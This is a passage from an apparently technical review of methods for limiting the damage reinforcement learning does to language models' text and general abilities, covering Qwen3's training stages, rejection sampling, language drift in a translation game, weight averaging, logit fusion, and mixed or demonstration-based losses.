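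On AlpacaEval, the step from R1-Zero to Dev1 added 25.4 points and the last RL stage added another 25.5, so much of the final model's good style came from further RL. That stage used a reward model trained on preferences only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. The team had found that longer training against the helpfulness reward kept raising the reward while performance on competitive programming fell.

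### Qwen3: supervised training of the RL checkpoint

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four training stages for the larger Qwen3 models. The first, a cold start, used solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, filtered to remove wrong answers, repetition, guesswork and mixed languages. The team kept this stage small to leave more room for improvement in RL. Reasoning RL then used GRPO on 3,995 problems whose answers could be checked automatically. It raised the AIME 2024 score of the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps.

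The next stage, called thinking mode fusion, applied SFT to the RL checkpoint so that one model could either reason at length or answer immediately, depending on a flag in the user's message. The training examples for immediate answers contained an empty reasoning block, which kept the layout the same in both modes. A final stage of general RL used rewards for more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using the correct format.

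To protect the reasoning that RL had taught, Yang and colleagues took the examples with reasoning from the RL checkpoint. They gave it the cold-start problems again and applied rejection sampling to its solutions. They selected the examples without reasoning to cover coding, mathematics, creative writing, translation and other tasks, and checked their quality with automatically generated checklists. They do not report the source of the answers without reasoning, the size of the dataset, the proportion of each type, or the learning rate.

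They do report scores for the 32-billion-parameter model, with reasoning turned on, after each of the last three stages. Arena-Hard is a preference test, LengthCtrl measures how closely a piece of creative writing matches a requested length, and ToolUse tests calls to other software. The last two are the team's own tests.

| Test | Reasoning RL | Fusion SFT | General RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
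| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The supervised stage improved the model's length control by 8.0 points and its instruction following by 5.4. Its score fell by 1.9 points on the AIME, or about half a problem, and by 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. There is no cold-start score for this model, so the share of the RL gain lost in the supervised stage is unknown. If RL raised its AIME score by 15 points, as it did for the largest model, the supervised stage removed about an eighth of that gain. In the mathematics experiment, SFT on another model's solutions removed more than three quarters of the gain.

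This is encouraging for recovery passes, but the source of the data may not explain all of the difference. Yang and colleagues did not try the same stage with reasoning examples from an outside model, and they may have used a lower learning rate. Their dataset also taught the model to answer without reasoning, which is a bigger change than repairing format and could account for some of the loss.

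The Qwen3 team thinks that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems. The LiveCodeBench score fell by another 1.5 points during general RL, which did not use SFT, and this gives the explanation some support. Later RL offset the C-Eval loss in the DeepSeek pipeline, but it did not offset the loss here. The team accepted the lower scores in return for a more versatile model.

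The table also doesn't show how much damage the supervised stage repaired. Yang and colleagues do not describe the RL checkpoint as unreadable, and its poor length control may have been present before RL. Comparing the RL checkpoint with the cold-start model on LengthCtrl and IFEval would have settled this.

Using the model's own answers also complicates the control in which the cold-start model gets the same extra SFT. If the SFT data consist of the RL checkpoint's solutions, the control will gain part of RL's improvement by training on them, as DeepSeek's base model did. A cleaner control would train the cold-start model on its own filtered solutions, but neither team reports such a model.

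### The distance to a filtered copy of the model

Why should a model's own answers do less damage? Consider what rejection sampling does to the probabilities of its outputs for one input. Let p be the RL checkpoint's distribution and a the probability that one of its outputs passes the filter. The surviving outputs have the distribution

$$q_{\text{RS}}(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/a & \text{if } y \text{ passes},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

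Now take any distribution q that contains only passing outputs. For these outputs p(y) equals a times q_RS(y), and substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{RS}})+\log\frac{1}{a}.$$

The smallest value is log(1/a), and only q_RS reaches it. So of all the ways to make every output pass, filtering the model's own outputs changes the model least. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove this in *RL's Razor* and use it to explain why RL changes a model conservatively.

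If 80% of the RL checkpoint's solutions are correct and 90% of those keep to one language, 72% pass the filter. Then a is 0.72, and the filtered solutions are at a distance of 0.33 from the model. A 5,000-token solution from another model can be much further away. If each token's log-probability is on average 0.1 lower under the RL checkpoint than under the model that wrote it, the distance is 500. The filter also gives the training its direction. If every output passed, the average SFT gradient on fresh samples would be zero, because the model would already match its target.

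The formula also shows where the method stops working. If only one output in a thousand is concise enough, the distance is still a modest 6.9, but the developer must generate about a thousand outputs for every example kept. If the RL checkpoint never writes a concise output, the developer has no examples to train on. The Thai titles, which were several times too long on average, might have been difficult to repair this way. DeepSeek avoided this problem by having another model rewrite R1-Zero's solutions.

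### Measured forgetting with a model's own data

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether distance from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO, and used no KL penalty in the GRPO runs. They then measured performance on six unrelated tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with RL had forgotten much less than those trained with SFT, and the difference was largest in mathematics.

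The researchers used a smaller experiment to compare many possible explanations. They trained a simple network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further to classify digits as odd or even. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 2 for an image of a 4. Many sets of answers would therefore earn a perfect score. SFT trained the network on an arbitrary one of these sets, while RL could lead to whichever set was closest to the network's existing answers.

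Forgetting on the clothing images followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the digit task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting there and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained much less, between 34% and 58%. This is a reason to be cautious about the idea that SFT undoes RL mainly because it changes the weights more.

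The researchers then identified the set of correct digit answers closest to the original network and used it for SFT. The network trained on these answers forgot even less than the one trained with RL. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and its balance of learning and forgetting matched RL's. Both results suggest that, for a recovery pass, the choice of reference data matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

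The theorem minimises the KL divergence averaged over the new model's outputs, but in the measurements, the divergence averaged over the original model's outputs predicted forgetting better. This second divergence is infinite when the original model sometimes produces failing outputs and the new model never does. The theorem's version predicted forgetting nearly as well in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.93, so the practical difference may be minor.

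A more serious question is how recently the model must have generated its own training data. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, a method that repeatedly sampled answers from the current model and trained on the correct ones behaved much like GRPO. Adding wrong answers from an outside source to ordinary SFT did not help, so they attributed RL's advantage to the fresh samples.

*Retaining by Doing* tested a more convenient version, in which Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters learned from correct answers that each model had generated once, before training. These models still forgot substantially more than models trained with RL to a similar level on the target task. SFT on answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 caused even more forgetting when the target was instruction following. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch was enough to reduce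 forgetting substantially, and so was using answers collected during an RL run for SFT. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases.

These findings seem to conflict with the theorem that filtered answers from the original model are the closest possible target. The likely reason is that SFT uses a limited number of sampled answers rather than the whole distribution, and repeated training on them can make the model favour their exact wording over equally good alternatives. The data also become less typical of the model as its weights change. A single epoch at a low learning rate should reduce both problems.

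*Retaining by Doing* also offers an explanation based on simulations with bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move to a new task, SFT forgot slightly less than RL. By the time each had gained 0.9 on the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old skill and RL had lost 0.70. When the model had separate curves for the old skill and the new task, SFT lost 0.12 and RL left the old curve almost unchanged. Lambert attributes the difference to RL training on the model's own samples.

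Qwen3's supervised stage used answers that the RL checkpoint had generated beforehand, an approach that *Retaining by Doing* found insufficient. *Retaining by Doing*, however, used such answers to teach a new task and measured forgetting on other tasks. In Qwen3, they covered the mathematics and coding that RL had improved, so the model practiced old skills on them while other examples taught the new mode. None of the forgetting experiments tested this use, and none started from an RL checkpoint with damaged formatting.

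### Outside data rewritten towards the model's style

When a model cannot produce good examples itself, one compromise is to rewrite outside examples into text it might have written. Earlier methods prompt the model to rephrase the reference solution. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that such a prompt leads to unnatural phrasing, and that the rewritten text may be typical of the model only when it is following that prompt. They therefore train the rewriter with RL.

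Their rewriter is the original model plus a small set of extra weights. Given a question and a reference solution, it writes a new solution. A rule checks the answer and a language model checks the reasoning, and a rewrite that fails gets no reward. A passing rewrite gets a higher reward if the original model, given only the question, assigns its tokens high probability. It also gets a higher reward if it differs from other passing rewrites. The final dataset keeps the reference solution wherever the rewrite fails the check.

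The team used 50,000 mathematics examples to train the rewriter and another 50,000 for SFT. It then compared SFT on the original and rewritten solutions. The table gives the change in points from the starting model, averaged over five mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Model | Mathematics, original data | Mathematics, rewritten data | General tests, original data | General tests, rewritten data |
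|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +2.98 | +2.68 | −4.74 | −1.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.91 | +2.22 | −7.95 | −2.04 |
| Mistral-7B | +5.75 | +5.86 | −7.77 | −2.98 |

Rewriting removed 62% to 74% of the loss on general tests and kept at least three quarters of the gain in mathematics. An earlier method that rewrites with a fixed prompt did worse on both, keeping 32% to 55% of the mathematics gain and losing 3.5 to 5.2 points on the general tests.

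However, applying this reward directly to a damaged RL checkpoint could preserve the damage. If RL has made long sentences or foreign words probable, a rewriter rewarded for probable text will put them back into the reference data. To prevent this, a developer would have to either add length and language checks to the test that every rewrite must pass or measure probability under the cold-start model. Wang and colleagues did not study this case because they started from ordinary instruction-following models with no format to repair.

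Another way to correct a model's own text is to have a teacher model assess it token by token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. Yang and colleagues compared this with RL on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger and better model raised it to 74.4 using 1,800. The student trains on its own text without having to imitate its own mistakes. To repair format without losing the gains from RL, a developer would need a teacher that writes well and reasons at least as well as the RL checkpoint. The cold-start model usually reasons less well than that checkpoint.

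## A translation game: resetting and averaging weights to stop language drift

A cold-start model writes more naturally than a damaged RL checkpoint, and a developer who has saved its weights can reuse them. Researchers developed several ways to do this while studying language drift, in which a model's text gradually departs from natural language as the model trains to succeed at a task. They usually tested these methods on small models playing a translation game. Related methods now exist for reasoning models with billions of parameters.

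### English between French and German

Lee, Cho and Kiela designed the game in 2019. One model, the sender, translates a French sentence into English, and a second model, the receiver, translates that English into German. Each first learns its language pair from a general translation dataset. The two then train together on captions for about 30,000 images, using only the French and German versions. Their score depends only on the German translation. Because the receiver can adapt to whatever the sender writes, the pair can score well using a private code instead of English.

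The usual measure is BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation, here from 0 to 100. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, report that joint training raised German BLEU by 11.32 points while English BLEU fell by 10.2. The results table in their appendix shows a larger English drop of nearly 15 points, from 29.39 to 14.5. The English captions ended in rows of full stops and contained invented words such as "acacgame".

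Lu and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator rather than RL in the strict sense. This approximation passes the gradient of the German loss back through the English words and is less noisy than RL. The drift also occurred with RL. In Lee and colleagues' original experiment, English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38 as German BLEU rose from 16.3 to 24.51.

### Seeded iterated learning

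The remedy that Lu and colleagues proposed, seeded iterated learning (SIL), alternates task training with short supervised phases:

1. Copy the current models, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the translation task for 4,000 steps, during which their English drifts a little.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions into English, always choosing the most probable next word.
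4. Train the student sender to reproduce those translations for 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver for 300 steps to understand it.
6. Begin the next round with these students.

After the first stage of pre-training, SIL uses no human-written English. It trains a less damaged model on text from a more damaged one, whereas a recovery pass trains a damaged model on clean text. DeepSeek similarly trained its base model on an RL checkpoint's solutions, but it filtered them and did this only twice, while SIL has no filter and repeats the cycle dozens of times. Lu and colleagues also tried restarting each student from the original pre-trained weights, and found that the German score soon stopped improving.

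Lu and colleagues argue that imitating drifted text can remove drift because the short imitation phase acts as a bottleneck. In 200 steps, the student can learn patterns that recur across many captions, but it has little time to memorise odd strings that occur in only a few. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, even though the student had just trained on the teacher's output. This result also fits a simpler explanation, which may account for part of the effect. The student starts from weights that have drifted less, and a short phase moves it only part of the way towards the teacher, so it would keep some of its older English whatever the text contained.

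If the bottleneck matters, a long imitation phase should hurt, because the student would eventually copy the teacher's faults too. The evidence comes from a toy game in which one network describes an object's five properties in five artificial words and another network reconstructs the object. When the student learned from the teacher's most probable messages, even a very long imitation phase did not hurt. The language score fell with longer training only when the student had to match the teacher's full probability distribution, which reveals much more about the teacher per example. When the task phase was too short, imitation kept interrupting progress on the task, and when it was too long, the teacher had already drifted badly before the student copied it.

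### Supervised self-play as the rival method

The main alternative, supervised self-play (S2P), keeps the original translation data in the loss throughout task training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Developers of summarisation and chat models have mixed losses in a similar way. In the translation game, a larger α preserves the English better but slows progress in German. The table gives averages over five runs, each measured at its best German score. "Surprise" is the average negative log-probability of the English under a language model trained on image captions, so lower values mean more fluent English. The last column shows how often an image-search model, given the English caption, picked the right picture out of 20.

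| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Surprise | Picture found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task loss only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| S2P, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| S2P, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
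| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

SIL had the best German score and lost no English BLEU. But it beat S2P with α = 1 by less than one point in German, and S2P did slightly better on English BLEU and on finding the picture. SIL made the English more fluent, as measured by the language model, but not more informative.

Human raters cast some doubt on the gain in fluency. They preferred SIL's English to the pre-trained model's in 60% of comparisons when they could see the French sentence, but preferred the pre-trained model's in 59% when they saw only the English and so judged mostly grammar. Neither difference was statistically clear. The test had only 22 people and fewer than a thousand comparisons across five sources of captions, so it could show little beyond the obvious damage from training on the task alone. SIL also still failed on rare words, producing "datawall" and "datad" when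 translating a caption about a man climbing a rock wall.

SIL protected against language drift only while it was in use. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply. Drift should also return when a recovery pass is followed by more RL with the same reward, because the pass repairs the text without changing the incentive.

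### Combining the two

In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer and found a weakness in each method. S2P kept its English intact for about 150,000 steps, then collapsed suddenly and reproducibly. SIL avoided the collapse, but its sender came to assign low probability to human English translations, even though a language model rated the sender's own English as likely.

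Lu and colleagues traced the collapse to a conflict between the two losses. The cosine of the angle between the losses' gradients is 1 when both push the weights the same way and −1 when they push in opposite directions. It stayed around 0 early in training and turned negative just as the English collapsed. The general translation data and the image captions use different vocabulary, which could explain the conflict. A larger α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. The timing doesn't prove that the conflict caused the collapse, and they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

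Their combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), trains the teacher with the S2P loss and then trains the student only on the teacher's text. With α = 0.5, it reached about the same German score as SIL and S2P after 200,000 steps, had the highest English BLEU and did not collapse. It predicted human translations better than SIL did but worse than S2P. The paper only plots these scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

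Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, adding human translations to the teacher's text during imitation. Results depended heavily on the proportions, and even the best mixture did worse than SSIL. The same problem could arise when recovery data combine a model's own answers with outside examples, as they may have in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek stages. But those stages used far larger models and filtered their data, so the difficulty may not carry over.

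### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, dropped the supervised phase altogether. Alongside the model in training, with weights θ, their method keeps a moving average of those weights and updates it after every step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

The average starts at the initial model, θ₀. At regular intervals the method replaces θ with the average and sets the average back to θ₀. RL then continues from the averaged weights. Replacing θ with θ₀ would remove all the drift but would also discard what the model had learned. The average is meant to remove some of the drift while keeping some of the learning.

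The reported settings make that compromise puzzling. In the translation game, η was 0.99 and resets came every 23,000 steps. By the formula, the last 460 steps before a reset make up 99% of the average, and the initial model has almost no influence. The method still restored the English, so either averaging out the noise of the most recent updates removes much of the drift, or the average changed more slowly in practice than the formula implies.

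Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the methods using larger Transformer models and REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. Each score is the average of five runs after 50,000 steps.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| RL | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| RL with the original data in the loss (S2P) | 32.2 | 35.2 |
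| SIL | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the English at its initial level and lost only 0.3 points of German BLEU compared with plain RL. After the first reset, the English score jumped and the German score dipped. The German score recovered within 5,000 steps, while the English score stayed above its pre-reset level. A repair method needs this pattern, in which the useful skill returns faster than the damage. However, the skill returns during the RL training that follows the reset, so a reset at the very end would leave the model with the lowered German score.

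SIL did worse than plain RL on both languages, even after extensive tuning and correspondence with Lu and colleagues, and the uncertainty on its English score was 4.4 points. This experiment differs from Lu and colleagues' in architecture and in how the task gradient reaches the sender, and SIL may depend on the less noisy gradient they used. The good results for SIL come from one group and one type of model.

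The benefit of Elastic Reset was harder to see on a larger model, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which learned to complete film reviews as positively as possible. A sentiment classifier provided the reward, and the baseline was PPO, the RL algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured drift by perplexity on real reviews, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting them.

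| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| PPO | 0.596 ± 0.02 | 33.45 ± 0.40 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 ± 0.02 | 33.32 ± 0.23 |

Both differences between the methods are smaller than the stated uncertainties. PPO raised perplexity by only 1.0, so there was little damage to prevent, and Elastic Reset prevented about an eighth of it. Noukhovitch and colleagues also report that Elastic Reset achieved higher reward than the baseline, with less loss of earlier ability, when training a technical question-answering chatbot built on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

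### Averaging the weights before and after RL

A developer with a finished RL checkpoint can skip the resets and average once:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RL}}.$$

At α = 0 the average is the model before RL, and at α = 1 it is the RL checkpoint. Averaging two independently trained networks usually fails, but it can work here because the RL checkpoint began as a copy of the pre-RL model, so corresponding weights still play similar roles.

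Lin and colleagues applied this formula to the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability when a model trains on human preferences. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), they found that simple averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than many more elaborate methods. In *WARP* (2024), Ramé and colleagues made averaging part of a longer procedure. They use a moving average of the policy as the reference for the KL penalty, merge the weights from several RL runs, interpolate the result back towards the initial model, and repeat. *SIFR* (2026) also recommends a moving-average reference, for RL on flow models, a type of generative model that turns noise into data. It adjusts the strength of the penalty after each round to keep drift near a fixed level.

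### Logit fusion

Averaging weights has no exact theory, because a network's output is not a simple function of its weights. Averaging the outputs is easier to analyse. Let h be a model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probabilities of the next token. Logit fusion runs both models and combines their scores:

$$p_\lambda=\operatorname{softmax}\left[\lambda\,h^{\text{RL}}+(1-\lambda)\,h^{\text{ref}}\right].$$

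This multiplies the two models' probabilities after raising them to the powers λ and 1 − λ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Take the stray English word in a Thai sentence that has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.2 after RL. If all the remaining probability in both models belongs to the correct Thai word, fusion with λ = 0.5 gives the English word

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.001\times 0.2}}{\sqrt{0.001\times 0.2}+\sqrt{0.999\times 0.8}}\approx 0.016.$$

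Fusing the models at the halfway point therefore removes more than nine-tenths of this fault. But it would weaken a useful step with the same probabilities just as much, and so would the KL penalty.

Fusing the models' probabilities over whole outputs is equivalent to changing the KL penalty in RL. The ratio of the RL optimum, π*, to the reference policy is proportional to e^(r/β). Raising this ratio to the power λ makes it proportional to e^(λr/β), which is what RL would have produced with a penalty of β/λ. Setting λ to 0.5 is therefore equivalent to doubling the KL penalty. In practice, developers must combine the models token by token, which only approximates this result.

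Under this interpretation, fusion cannot remove the verbosity RL added without also losing some of the accuracy it gained, because both came from the same reward and weaken together. In the earlier case of four possible summaries, RL with β = 0.5 raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.85 and verbosity from 0.10 to 0.50. With λ = 0.5, the same formula gives an accuracy of 0.66 and a verbosity of 0.25, so fusion removes about 60% of the added verbosity but loses over 40% of the accuracy gain. A recovery pass can in principle do better, since its reference data can be both accurate and concise.

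### Flexible Realignment

DeRa, a 2024 method, applied logit fusion during generation, which roughly doubled the time and memory needed. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model to match the fused probabilities. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that wrote very long solutions. DeepScaleR, an RL-trained version of the same model, was more accurate and more concise. They trained the original model for 200 steps towards mixtures of the two models' probabilities, including mixtures with the mixing weight λ above 1, which exaggerate the changes that RL made.

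| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | |
| Fused, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17.4% |
| After RL (DeepScaleR) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9% |
| Fused, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5% |
| Fused, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8% |
| Fused with λ = 2, second round | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 54.6% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their model uses 54.6% fewer tokens with no loss in performance, but their baseline is the model before RL. The same model scores 8.3 points lower than DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, 5.4 lower on AIME 2025 and 3.9 lower on MATH-500, so shortening the outputs removed most of the accuracy that RL had added. A further round cut the tokens by 60.5% and lowered the AIME 2024 score to 14.6, half the score before RL.

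The row with λ = 0.5 is the relevant one for repairing RL damage, because it moves the model back towards its state before RL. Averaged over the three tests, it keeps 90% of the accuracy gain but only about half of the change in length. RL had improved the length here, so undoing half of that change was unwelcome. If RL had instead made a similar model's outputs too long, the same setting might remove half the excess with little loss of accuracy. The 90% is rough, since the AIME sets are small and the fused model also trained on solutions that DeepScaleR may not have seen. Still, it is better than the proportional trade-off in the four-summary case.

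Zhu and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off in chat. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on human preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without sampling new ones, and then mixed the logits of the models from before and after training. DPO raised the Arena-Hard preference score from 8.3 to 45.1 but lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 82.2 to 72.7. Mixing with λ = 0.5 gave scores of 30.5 and 77.8, which recovered just over half of the lost accuracy and kept 60% of the preference gain. In Llama3.1-8B, the same training slightly improved mathematics, so there was no loss to recover. How much accuracy fusion can recover, and how much of the preference gain it keeps, evidently depends on the model and the task, and a developer can find out only by testing several values of λ.

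### Data and compute

These methods mostly need less new data than a recovery pass, and some need none. In the follow-up, Lu and colleagues timed SIL and related methods over 200,000 training steps on one type of GPU. Ordinary task training took 17 hours.

| Method | Reference outputs needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery pass on Thai titles | 10,000 | one epoch of SFT after RL |
| SIL | none after pre-training | 18 hours against 17 |
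| S2P | the original supervised data, throughout | 24 hours against 17 |
| SSIL | the original supervised data, in the teacher phase | 24 hours against 17 |
| Elastic Reset | none | a second copy of the weights, and RL steps to regain lost progress |
| Weight averaging | none | evaluation of several mixtures |
| Logit fusion while generating | none | about twice the time and memory per answer |
| Training towards fused logits | 3,200 existing solutions | 200 steps, with two other models supplying the targets |

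SIL added only 6% to the training time in these measurements, although Noukhovitch and colleagues describe it as compute-intensive. The share could be larger for a reasoning model, because the teacher would have to generate thousands of tokens per example instead of a short caption. Training towards fused logits appears to take little compute compared with the 3,800 GPU hours DeepScaleR's RL took, but it cannot replace that RL run because it needs the finished RL model.

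The more important difference is when a developer can use each method. SIL, S2P, SSIL and Elastic Reset change the training run itself, so they cannot help once RL has finished. Weight averaging and logit fusion work on a finished checkpoint, but only if the developer still has the model from before RL and that model writes well. The Thai cold-start model wrote titles of roughly the right kind, so averaging would have been a natural baseline for its recovery pass. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly from a base model that had never learned to explain its answers to a user, so averaging could not have supplied the missing explanations.

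## Keeping reference data in the loss during reinforcement learning

Developers can use the reference data during RL, rather than in a recovery pass afterward, so that the reward is less likely to degrade the text. Supervised self-play did this in the translation game, and SRFT's single-stage method did it in competition mathematics. The idea is older than either, and recent versions replace the SFT loss with a reward for resembling the reference data.

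### News summaries with a mixed loss

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small recurrent network to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. They began with SFT and then continued from the same weights in two ways, once with RL alone and once with a mixed loss:

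$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984.$$

The two losses have different scales, so the weight makes the mix look more lopsided than it is. At each step the model writes one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. The RL loss multiplies the log-probability of the sampled summary by the difference between the two summaries' ROUGE scores. If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and the sampled summary scores 0.05 higher, each of its words gets a weight of about 0.05, against 0.0016 for each word of the reference. The RL term still weighs about thirty times as much, and the SFT term dominates only when the two summaries score almost the same.

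Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL alone gave the highest overlap scores and by far the least readable summaries. One summary broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the other two models' summaries of the same article. The mixed loss avoided this loss of readability but kept only 39% of RL's gain in ROUGE-L. The mixed loss kept 94% of the gain on a second dataset, from the New York Times, though nobody rated the readability of those summaries.

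The raters also found the RL summaries less relevant than the SFT ones. RL alone had therefore produced no gain in content for a recovery pass to preserve, unless the broken sentences kept the raters from noticing one. The mixed loss raised relevance by 0.31 over SFT, a small difference that the paper reports without a margin of error. Its summaries could also be readable but wrong. In one, a sentence about the racing drivers Nico Rosberg and Lewis Hamilton became a claim that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

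### Pre-training text in InstructGPT

OpenAI added a similar term when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right].$$

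The reward r comes from a model of human preferences, and the KL penalty ties the policy to the SFT model. The last term was meant to protect general abilities. It trains on ordinary pre-training text z, which has no example answers from which the model could learn a layout or a suitable length.

Without this term, RL lowered the model's scores on several public language tests. Adding it made the drops smaller on all of them and raised the score on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, above GPT-3's. The model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Human preference for its answers hardly changed.

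OpenAI's team also tried a stronger KL penalty. It reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the two reading scores, whereas one value of γ restored both while reducing the reward only slightly. The KL penalty likely did worse because it measures drift only on the prompts in the RL data, while pre-training text includes subjects that those prompts don't cover.

### Aiming for the reward of a demonstration

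Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, changed what RL aims for. For each input x they take a demonstration y_d, meaning a good reference output, and score it with the same reward model r. The policy then earns the most when its own output gets the same score:

$$r_{\text{demo}}(x,y)=-\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\right)^2.$$

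In the earlier GRPO example, the reward for each of the four news summaries was the share of ten key facts that it included. If the demonstration includes six of those facts, it scores 0.6.

| Output | Ordinary reward | Ordinary advantage | Demonstration reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a run-on sentence with nine facts | 0.9 | +1.41 | −0.09 | −1 |
| B: an ordinary sentence with six facts | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
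| C: an ordinary sentence with six facts | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D: a crisp sentence with three facts | 0.3 | −1.41 | −0.09 | −1 |

Standard RL reinforces the run-on sentence, while the new objective reinforces the two ordinary sentences. But the new objective doesn't use the demonstration's wording, so a run-on sentence with six facts would earn the full reward, and a well-written sentence with nine would lose as much reward as A does.

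Rita and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 22,000 posts with demonstrations. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the reward r, and a language model rated verbosity from 0 to 1.

| Training | Reward model score | Tokens | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Before training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.89 |
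| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.74 |
| RL without a KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.84 |
| RL with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.89 |
| Demonstration reward | 4.17 | 138 | 0.87 |
| RL with a tuned length reward | 4.68 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Demonstration reward for preference and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.40 |

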